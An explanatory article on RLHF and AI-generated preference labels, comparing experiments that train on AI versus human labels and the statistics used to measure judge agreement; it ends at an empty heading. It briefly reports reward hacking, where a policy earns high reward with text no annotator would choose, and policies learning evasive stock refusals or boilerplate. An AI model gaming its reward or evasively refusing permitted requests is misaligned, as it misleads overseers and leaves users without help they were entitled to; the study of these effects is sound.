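# Whether AI preference labels match human values, and how to test them against human judgments

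## How preference labels are made and used in training

A language model learns to write fluently by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, but this does not teach it which of several fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers teach it this afterwards, largely through preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. In early systems the labeller was a person. Now it is often another language model prompted to make the comparison, which raises the question of whether these AI labels match what people value.

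Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma." GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

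The label records only that choice, not the annotator's reason for it. The second answer is more up to date (Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018), but it is also longer and more cautious, and any of these differences may have mattered to the annotator. Training has to use many thousands of such choices to infer what annotators meant by them.

### From human labels to a trained model

The people who give these labels are usually paid contractors who follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test, and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, because ranking *K* responses yields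 *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each.

Preference labels depend a good deal on the instructions labellers receive. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways in the two phases without changing their mind.

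Labels on some tens of thousands of prompts cannot cover everything users will ask, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It is typically a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*) of response *y* to prompt *x*. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Write *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the other. The model then gives the probability of the label as

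$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being labelled the better one. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)).

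Suppose a reward model starts out scoring the Zuma answer at 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer at 0. The formula then gives the annotator's choice, the Ramaphosa answer, a probability of 38%, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. Training raises the Ramaphosa answer's score and lowers the Zuma answer's, and once the Ramaphosa answer leads by two points, the loss has fallen to 0.13.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero). A label therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good; one is preferred even when both are bad.

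The last step trains the policy, the model that will answer users. It usually starts as a copy that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written answers. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, write the full reward as

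$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability the policy now gives to the response, π<sup>SFT</sup> is the probability its starting version gave, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer. It also keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. Far from that range the scores are guesswork, and a policy can earn high reward with text that no annotator would choose, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

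This sequence, from human labels through a reward model to a policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels. In standard RLHF, the final stage uses no labels; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without them. The policy is trained on the reward model's scores, which extrapolate from the annotator's choice about South Africa and thousands of others. If annotators generally liked caveats, the policy will learn to add them even to answers that nobody compared. Ouyang and colleagues' own model hedged on simple questions, and they suspected a similar cause, since they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility.

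### How a language model makes a label

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with an AI model and can leave the rest of the training pipeline unchanged. For example, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf model, Google's PaLM 2, as the labeller. Their prompt began with instructions, which could be a single sentence asking which response is better or a page of criteria like those given to human annotators. For summaries, the long version defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The prompt could then include one or more worked examples, followed by the text and its two candidate responses. It ended with a cue such as "Preferred Response=", which makes "1" or "2" the natural continuation.

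Lee and colleagues derived each label from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), rather than from its written answer. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. The order in which a model sees two candidates can sway its choice, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

In the South African example, with invented numbers, the model might see the Zuma answer first and give "1" a probability of 0.27 and "2" a probability of 0.63. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.3 for the Zuma answer and 0.7 for the Ramaphosa answer. When the order is reversed, the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.9. Its average is 0.8, so the label is 0.2 for the Zuma answer and 0.8 for the Ramaphosa answer. If the model had instead given 0.9 to whichever answer came first, both answers would have averaged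 0.5, and the label would have shown no preference.

Researchers can also have the model reason before it chooses. Lee and colleagues, for example, first asked the model to explain which response was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and called the model again to get the probabilities.

The reward model can train on fractional labels directly. For a label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, above the other. With an all-or-nothing label on a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A fractional label in a sense carries more information than a person's click, but the 0.8 is one model's confidence under one set of instructions. Human judgments are needed to test whether eight people in ten would choose the same answer.

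Values can enter preference labels through written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method in which the labelling model sees a conversation, a principle, and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers wrote 16 principles about harm and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the model should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". When the model reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% because it had already picked a winner in its written reasoning, so the researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a clamped label corresponds to a score gap of at most about 0.4 points.

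The term "AI feedback" can be misleading. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both. The model that did the reasoning for the AI labels had itself been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels, so human judgment had already shaped it.

An AI judge can also score responses directly, without preference labels. A reward model trains mostly on responses from an early version of the policy, and its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried having the AI judge score each response from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. OpenAI had used a related method for GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that classifiers built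 on GPT-4 checked outputs against rules that people had written. Testing such a judge against human labels requires comparing which of two responses it scores higher with which one people preferred.

### The claim at issue

Bai and colleagues claimed that models trained with AI labels for harmlessness did as well as models trained with human labels, or better, as judged by crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues made a similar claim across three tasks. The strong form of the claim is that a model trained on AI labels can be more aligned than one trained on human labels.

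This claim is odd if taken literally. If alignment means satisfying human preferences, and human labels record those preferences, then labels that imitate them should at best match them. The claim makes sense only if the human labels in the training set fall short of some further standard, perhaps because annotators hurried or had poor instructions, and the AI labels come closer to it. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs to say what that standard is.

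Developers have good reasons to hope that AI preference labels match human values, the most obvious being that AI labels cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated, at 2023 prices, that a comparison costs about $0.06 with GPT-4 as labeller and $0.67 with a human annotator. The GPT-4 figure covers two calls with a prompt of about 830 tokens and a short explanation, and the human figure is based on a person reading 304 words. The estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI labelling.

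AI labelling is also faster to revise. When the objective changes, a developer can rewrite the AI labeller's instructions and run it again instead of collecting a new round of labels from people. Bai and colleagues also argue that AI labelling is more transparent, because anyone can read its 16 principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and say what a model would learn from them together. They also wanted supervision that could keep pace with systems more capable than the people overseeing them, provided the supervising model stays aligned with its developers' goals. They conceded that automating labelling decisions could obscure them. None of these reasons for using AI labels is evidence that the labels are accurate.

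At least one leading developer used AI feedback in training in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document describing the values it wants them to have. It stated at the time that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic also engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The card's passage on these workers does not give the split between human and AI labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists both synthetic text and preference data among the training materials.

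### What a label can be checked against

"Matching human values" can mean consistency or fidelity, and labels can have one without the other. Consistency is how closely AI labels match the labels people give to the same comparisons. Fidelity is how well labels reflect the values they ought to express, including where human labels are mistaken.

An annotator who has not followed South African politics since 2016 might pick the Zuma answer. An AI label for Ramaphosa would then be inconsistent with the human label but more faithful to what the annotator wants, which is presumably a correct answer. In another pair, a false answer that is longer and more polished may mislead both the annotator and the AI judge, so that their labels are perfectly consistent but wrong. A high match with human labels is therefore good evidence of fidelity only where the human labels are good.

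As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. A model that succeeds in such an evaluation has fitted those people's judgments, but the judgments may not "capture what we really care about". Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

Studies differ in which human judgments they want AI labels to match. The easiest to measure is the choice of a typical annotator, because researchers can give several annotators the same comparison and see how often the AI label agrees with them. But what is typical depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, hired labellers because they lacked the time to do all the comparisons, and trained those labellers to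 agree with them. An AI judge that matched these labels would indirectly be matching the researchers' judgment.

Another target is what a person would endorse after reflection, given the relevant facts and enough time to check them. For the South African question, this comes close to asking which answer is true. The target is harder to apply to medical advice, where the annotator may not know enough to judge, and harder still to a moral question on which informed people still disagree. Lee and colleagues are confident in AI labels, but they hold that in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, the gold standard should be human experts trained to apply strict policies.

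No single person's label can represent what a population values, however well informed that person is. Ouyang and colleagues described their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of them admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not think that averaging over more people would always be right. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labellers from that group.

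The standard reward model is poorly suited to this last target. If 60% of labels favour one answer, Bradley-Terry scores that answer about 0.4 points higher, whether every annotator was mildly unsure or two groups held firm and opposite views. The policy therefore receives the same signal in both cases.

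## Experiments that trained models on AI labels and on human labels

A controlled test of AI labels would start from one model and one set of response pairs, train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and then ask people which policy answers better. Most experiments don't meet this standard, often because the instructions, the starting model or the people judging the results changed along with the labeller. Any of these changes can make a policy look better or worse regardless of who labelled its training data.

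### Instructions that changed along with the labeller

Bai and colleagues compared their models in live conversations. At each turn, a crowdworker wrote a message, two models replied, and the crowdworker picked one reply. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to compute Elo scores for 24 snapshots of models at different stages of training. Elo, the chess rating system, is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained on AI labels for harmlessness scored as less harmful than those trained on human labels.

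However, the evaluators had different instructions from the crowdworkers who labelled the training data. Those crowdworkers judged only harmfulness, and they often rewarded stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues asked the evaluators to choose the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. The policy trained on human labels had therefore learned to give evasive refusals, which its evaluators were told to penalise. Its harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive.

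Another of their measurements fits this explanation. They trained a model to predict how harmful crowdworkers would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, with no penalty for evasive answers. On 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 responses to each, the policy trained on human labels became steadily less harmful during training, as did the policies trained on AI labels. The scale is rough, because crowdworkers differed in how they used it. Still, the policy trained on human labels improved on this scale while its Elo score for harmlessness fell, so the Elo result partly reflects evasiveness.

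The policies also had different starting points. Before any AI labelling, Bai and colleagues had a helpful model answer 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The model then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using one of the written principles each time. They fine-tuned a model on the rewrites and began reinforcement learning from that model. The policies trained on human labels began from a plain pretrained model, which was less helpful and more harmful. The human labels came mostly from workers on Upwork and MTurk, while the evaluations came from Surge AI workers.

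Bai and colleagues also tested AI labels without training a policy on them. They used 438 pairs of responses that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked, 221 from earlier work and 217 harder ones, some of which pitted an evasive answer against a harmless and helpful one. Large models that reasoned before choosing came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers expected from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive. But accuracy here meant agreement with the researchers' own rankings, so a reward model that had learned from crowdworkers to favour evasive answers would presumably score lower on the pairs that included one.

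Too much training on AI labels made the policies harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such questions. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The experiment shows that written principles and AI labels can produce a model that people judge to be fairly harmless. It is a weak comparison of AI and human labellers, because the instructions and starting models also differed. Lee and colleagues say that the experiment left open whether AI feedback can replace human feedback.

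### Replacing only the labels

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to fill that gap. They used datasets of response pairs that people had already labelled, with about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and over 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. They then had PaLM 2 Large, the biggest model in its family, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model, starting from the same baseline. For summaries and helpfulness, evaluators ranked the policies' responses to the same input, without ties. For harmlessness, they judged each response separately because many were equally safe. Three people judged the responses to each input, for about 2,000 inputs in total.

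| Human evaluation by Lee and colleagues | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
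| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

People tend to prefer longer summaries, and both trained policies wrote longer ones than the baseline. The average length was 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the baseline. To adjust for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. The adjustment removes more than half of each policy's margin over the baseline on summaries, but the two policies stay as close to each other as before. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment depends on the regression's accuracy. They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither kind of label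 gave a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length.

The differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the labels are equally good. If a comparison used 500 inputs, for example, its margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so it could miss a modest advantage for either labeller.

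The two training setups also differed in smaller ways. The AI labels were fractional, while each human label gave full preference to one response. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, each chosen because it worked better with that model's labels. An AI judge also helped choose which checkpoint of each policy went to the human evaluators. The AI labels were not fully independent of human labels either, because Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts per task and kept the one whose labels best matched a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 human labels.

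With those prompts, the AI labels agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure overstates agreement because Lee and colleagues computed it only on pairs where the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which are presumably easier. They compare it with a 73–77% agreement rate between people on the same kind of summaries, but report no such filter for that rate.

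AI labels clearly outperformed human labels only on harmlessness. A preference for evasive answers in the human labels is unlikely to explain this, since evasive answers count as harmless on this measure. The AI labeller disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels, yet evaluators found the policy trained on its labels more harmless, which is some evidence that AI labels can improve on human ones. But the evaluators judged only harm, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%, and the result doesn't show how useful the more harmless policy was.

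*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes results like these to the consistency of AI labellers, which it says eliminates the noise, fatigue and disagreement found among crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation, and their data fit it poorly because their AI labeller was not free of noise either. When they swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. Averaging over both orders reduces the effect of this bias.

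*RLTHF* (2025) reports a later comparison that used the same sources of data and a newer labeller, GPT-4o. Policies were trained by direct preference optimization on either GPT-4o's labels or the original human ones. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained on AI labels beat its fine-tuned baseline 59.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for human labels. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the figures were 49.2% and 55.7%, so the AI labels brought no improvement over the baseline.

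The cause of the shortfall is unclear, because the judge in that comparison was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the training method also differed from Lee and colleagues'. Still, the shortfall is evidence against assuming that a stronger labeller will close the gap by itself. Liu and colleagues (2026) say that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. The evidence is stronger for summarization, where both experiments found near-parity. For dialogue, whether AI feedback matches human feedback seems to depend on the labeller, the training method and the judge's criteria.

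### Gains that come from a stronger model

PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the policy that learned from its labels. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Some of the benefit of AI labels may therefore come from access to a more capable model. If so, a developer might do just as well by training the small model to imitate the large model's answers instead.

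Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this alternative on several open models. They took their prompts from ShareGPT, which pairs user requests with GPT-3.5's answers. Following the usual recipe, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest, using direct preference optimization. This beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points.

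Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, without any preference labels. For every open model they tested, the result matched or beat the version trained on GPT-4's labels. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers for the initial fine-tuning and the labels, training on the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. They conclude that the labels had mostly made up for weak answers in the fine-tuning data.

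The paper illustrates the likely reason imitating a strong teacher can work better than training on preference labels with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A weak policy mostly gives answers around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher gives answers around the 80th. Preference labels on pairs of the weak policy's answers identify the better of two mediocre answers, so training on them can only shift the policy towards the better end of what it already produces. Imitating the teacher moves the policy directly to the 80th percentile. Labels could do better than imitation if the policy sometimes produced answers above the teacher's level, because training could then reinforce those answers.

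Sharma and colleagues trained none of their policies on human labels, and AI did all the scoring. The judge was the same model that had supplied the labels. This should have favoured the policies trained on those labels, which makes the success of plain imitation more striking. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to RLHF. People find it easier to compare long answers than to write them, so preference labels may help more when the answers being imitated were written by people.

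Lee and colleagues' win rates for summarization are relative to a baseline that learned from the summaries in the Reddit dataset. Evaluators preferred the outputs of both the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels to those summaries about 80% of the time. A baseline trained on better examples might have left less to gain from either kind of label. Lee and colleagues do not report a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries, which would have tested this.

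However, they also tried labellers no bigger than the policy. With labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the policy still beat the summary baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with labels from PaLM 2 Large (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). They also had the small model score responses directly during training, without a reward model. Policies trained this way beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpfulness. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, so the gain can't have come from distilling a stronger model. A model can evidently improve using its own judgments, at least on a task where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

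### When people prefer answers that are less correct

A preferred answer can still be a bad one, so Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024), in *HRLAIF*, also asked whether each answer was satisfactory by itself, meaning honest, harmless and effective in helping the user. They had GPT-3.5 label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, and trained a policy built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. About 20 annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, then evaluated the policy on 240 Chinese prompts.

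The policy trained on the AI labels won 58.1% of comparisons with its starting model, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. That is 11 fewer satisfactory answers on 240 prompts, a drop that could partly be due to chance. The average score on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Label accuracy varied widely with the kind of prompt. Li and colleagues had people check 500 pairs in each main category. Leaving out ties, GPT-3.5's labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would get 50%. GPT-3.5 tended to choose the more detailed and better-presented answer even when that answer was wrong.

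Two of their examples show how a policy trained on such labels can win more comparisons while getting worse. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, every version of the model correctly answered $28.75, but people preferred the trained version because it also showed its working. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained version added an inaccurate description of the poem, and the annotators marked the answer unsatisfactory.

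To correct this, Li and colleagues first had the AI model compare each response's final answer with a known solution. They then ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, and the AI labeller compared the reasoning only among the correct responses. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The policy trained on the new labels gave satisfactory answers 65.0% of the time, slightly more than the starting model, and still won 56.9% of comparisons with it.

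The study has no policy trained on human labels, so it doesn't show that human labellers would have avoided the problem. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and a current model would make fewer mistakes about restaurant tips and exam questions. Li and colleagues expected that even GPT-4 would only partly solve the problem, because no labeller checks every detail of every answer. Their fix also requires questions with known answers, which most requests for advice don't have.

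Lee and colleagues' forced rankings could hide the same problem, so they looked for it. They read through summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as giving an author's age as 20 when the author had not mentioned it. The policy trained on AI labels was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. Annotators then ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy wrote which. Their rankings showed no significant difference between the policies, though a sample of 70 would reveal only a large difference.

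### Whether closer agreement gives better policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether labels that agree more often with human choices produce better policies. If they reliably did, developers could compare labellers by agreement rate without training a policy on each set of labels. The study used two sets of labels from PaLM 2 Large. A short prompt gave labels that agreed with human choices 76.1% of the time, and a detailed prompt with reasoning gave 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the second set in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after adjustment for length.

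That is a large effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement, and it comes from a single pair of policies. Their other results for summaries suggest the relationship is much less consistent. Where the table gives two values, they come from separate evaluations of the same labelling method.

| Labels used for summaries | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy of the reward model | Win rate over baseline | Adjusted for length |
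|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Large, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| Human | – | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |

The labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small were far less accurate than the others, yet the policy trained on them did about as well. Lee and colleagues also measured the reward models' accuracy on human labels held back from training, but ranking the models by accuracy did not correctly rank the policies. The short prompt produced the more accurate reward model but the worse policy. Results for the same labelling method also varied by several points between evaluations, as much as most of the differences between methods. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's usefulness ultimately has to be judged by training a policy with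 it and having people evaluate the result.

One reason agreement can mislead is that it counts all errors alike. Suppose people prefer one response with probability *p*, and a labeller reverses their choice at random with probability *e*. The labeller then prefers that response with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If people prefer an answer 90% of the time and the labeller reverses a quarter of their choices at random, the labeller still prefers it 70% of the time. As long as the labeller reverses fewer than half of the choices, a reward model can recover people's order of preference with enough labels. A labeller that disagrees with people equally often, but always in favour of the longer answer, trains the reward model to reward length, and more labels reinforce this. GPT-3.5's preference for detailed answers in Li and colleagues' experiment was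 an error of this kind. PaLM 2 Extra-Small's errors may have been closer to random. It chose the same position in both orders 56% of the time, and averaging the two orders largely cancels that bias.

Evidence from outside language models also suggests that strong agreement isn't necessary. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Their synthetic labeller was a script that scored each movement with the task's hand-written reward formula and picked the one with the higher score. Each human label was the majority choice of 50 people who watched the same pair of clips.

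In the first round of labelling, people and the script judged the same clips. They agreed on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues then trained policies on each set of labels and scored them with the formula, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on the formula itself. Policies trained on human labels scored 0.87 for walking, 0.66 for standing and 1.01 for running, while those trained on the script's labels scored 0.69, 0.54 and 0.96. The scores were closest for running, where people and the script agreed least. Human labels led to higher scores on all three tasks even though the script's labels were based on the same formula used for scoring, perhaps because people could call a tie, whereas the script never did.

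The two kinds of policy performed almost identically until the tenth and last round of labels. After that, the policies trained on the script's labels did better, especially at standing, where they scored 0.96 and those trained on people's labels scored 0.61. The measure favours the script, but training on people's labels also had a real problem, because the figure that was supposed to learn to walk ran instead. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer guide the policy as well once its movements came close to the target.

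They also tried training only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among the 50 people. This did worse than training on 100 pairs chosen at random for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and made little difference for running. Pairs on which everyone agrees may be too easy to teach a reward model much. If the same holds for language, an AI labeller could raise its agreement rate by matching people on obvious pairs without becoming more useful on the close ones, where a policy has the most to learn.

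## Measures of agreement and what they can hide

Researchers usually report a single number for how well an AI judge matches people. That number depends on the formula, which comparisons they include, and whose labels they use as the reference. Two studies can therefore report very different agreement for equally good judges.

### Correcting for chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two labellers make the same choice. For *N* comparisons with labels *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub>, it is

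$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The rate ignores how much agreement would arise by luck. Two people who flipped coins would agree on about half of all pairs, so 60% on a two-way choice is poor. It also counts a disagreement over two nearly equal answers the same as a failure to notice a plain falsehood.

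Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>, and rescaling so that perfect agreement is 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> and *q*<sub>k</sub> are the shares of items that each labeller gave label *k*. A κ of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than chance would predict.

*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, gives enough detail to calculate κ by hand. Two AI judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, marked 9,874 checklist items as pass or fail and agreed on 92.8% of them. DeepSeek passed 82.1% of the items and Qwen 88.0%. If they had passed items at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.821 × 0.880 + 0.179 × 0.120, or 74.4%. So κ is (0.928 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744), or 0.72. The raw agreement rate obscures how often the judges disagreed about failures.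 Qwen passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers, even if different people labelled different items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is how often two labels on the same item differ, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. On a rating scale, researchers can give a disagreement between 1 and 2 less weight than one between 1 and 4.

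Both measures come from research on human labellers. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that α indicates reliability only if the labellers are interchangeable. A person and an AI judge are not interchangeable when the person's label is the standard. Correcting for chance agreement also cannot reveal a systematic bias, such as the preference for detailed answers that Li and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

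### When one label dominates

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge a medical chatbot's answers. The models marked whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeking medical services, or getting lab tests or seeing a specialist. Two of the models, OLMo and Qwen, agreed on 79% of the labels for home management, with a κ of 0.48. They agreed on 96.2% of the labels for tests and specialists, but κ was lower, at 0.375.

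Nearly all the answers got a "no" for tests and specialists, so the two judges would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance, compared with about 60% for home management. The third judge, Llama, agreed with OLMo on 97.6% of the labels for tests and specialists, but κ was zero. A judge that always answered "no" would get a similar result.

The average κ across all three labels was 0.118, and a dominant label only partly explains why it was so low. Raw agreement was also low on two of the labels. Llama marked nearly every answer as advising home management and medical services, and it agreed with OLMo on 31% of the home management labels and 16% of the medical services labels.

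Researchers differ on what a low κ means when raw agreement is high. Liu, Qiu and colleagues take it as evidence that the models don't agree on which answers deserve a "yes". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes it to the measure. Its AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had κ values of −0.01 and −0.02 with human annotators on two rare kinds of violation by coding agents, because a few disagreements on rare cases outweighed agreement on everything else. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves κ out for this reason. It reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives to κ, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, whose estimates of chance agreement stay low when one label dominates.

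Both sides have a point, but changing the formula can't supply missing evidence. If hardly any items deserve a "yes", the data provide little evidence of whether a labeller can recognise one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports α, κ and raw agreement together, so readers can at least see the problem. Agreement on the rare label alone, like the count of items that DeepSeek failed, would show it more directly.

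With preference labels, one label can dominate only because of how researchers code the choice. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which the human raters were unanimous. The raters preferred GPT-3.5 in 24 of them, and the AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, preferred it in all 26. The judge and the raters agreed 92% of the time, but α was −0.02 because *D*<sub>o</sub> (2/26, or 0.077) was slightly larger than *D*<sub>e</sub> (about 0.075). *D*<sub>e</sub> was that low because only two of the 52 labels were not for GPT-3.5.

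If the labels had instead recorded whether the first or the second answer won, with the order shuffled, each label would have come up about half the time and the same choices would have given a κ of about 0.85. The low value still reflects a real gap, because there is no evidence that the judge can spot cases where the weaker model did better. That gap matters for training a reward model on the labels, but much less for finding out which of the two models people prefer.

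### Why correlation is not agreement

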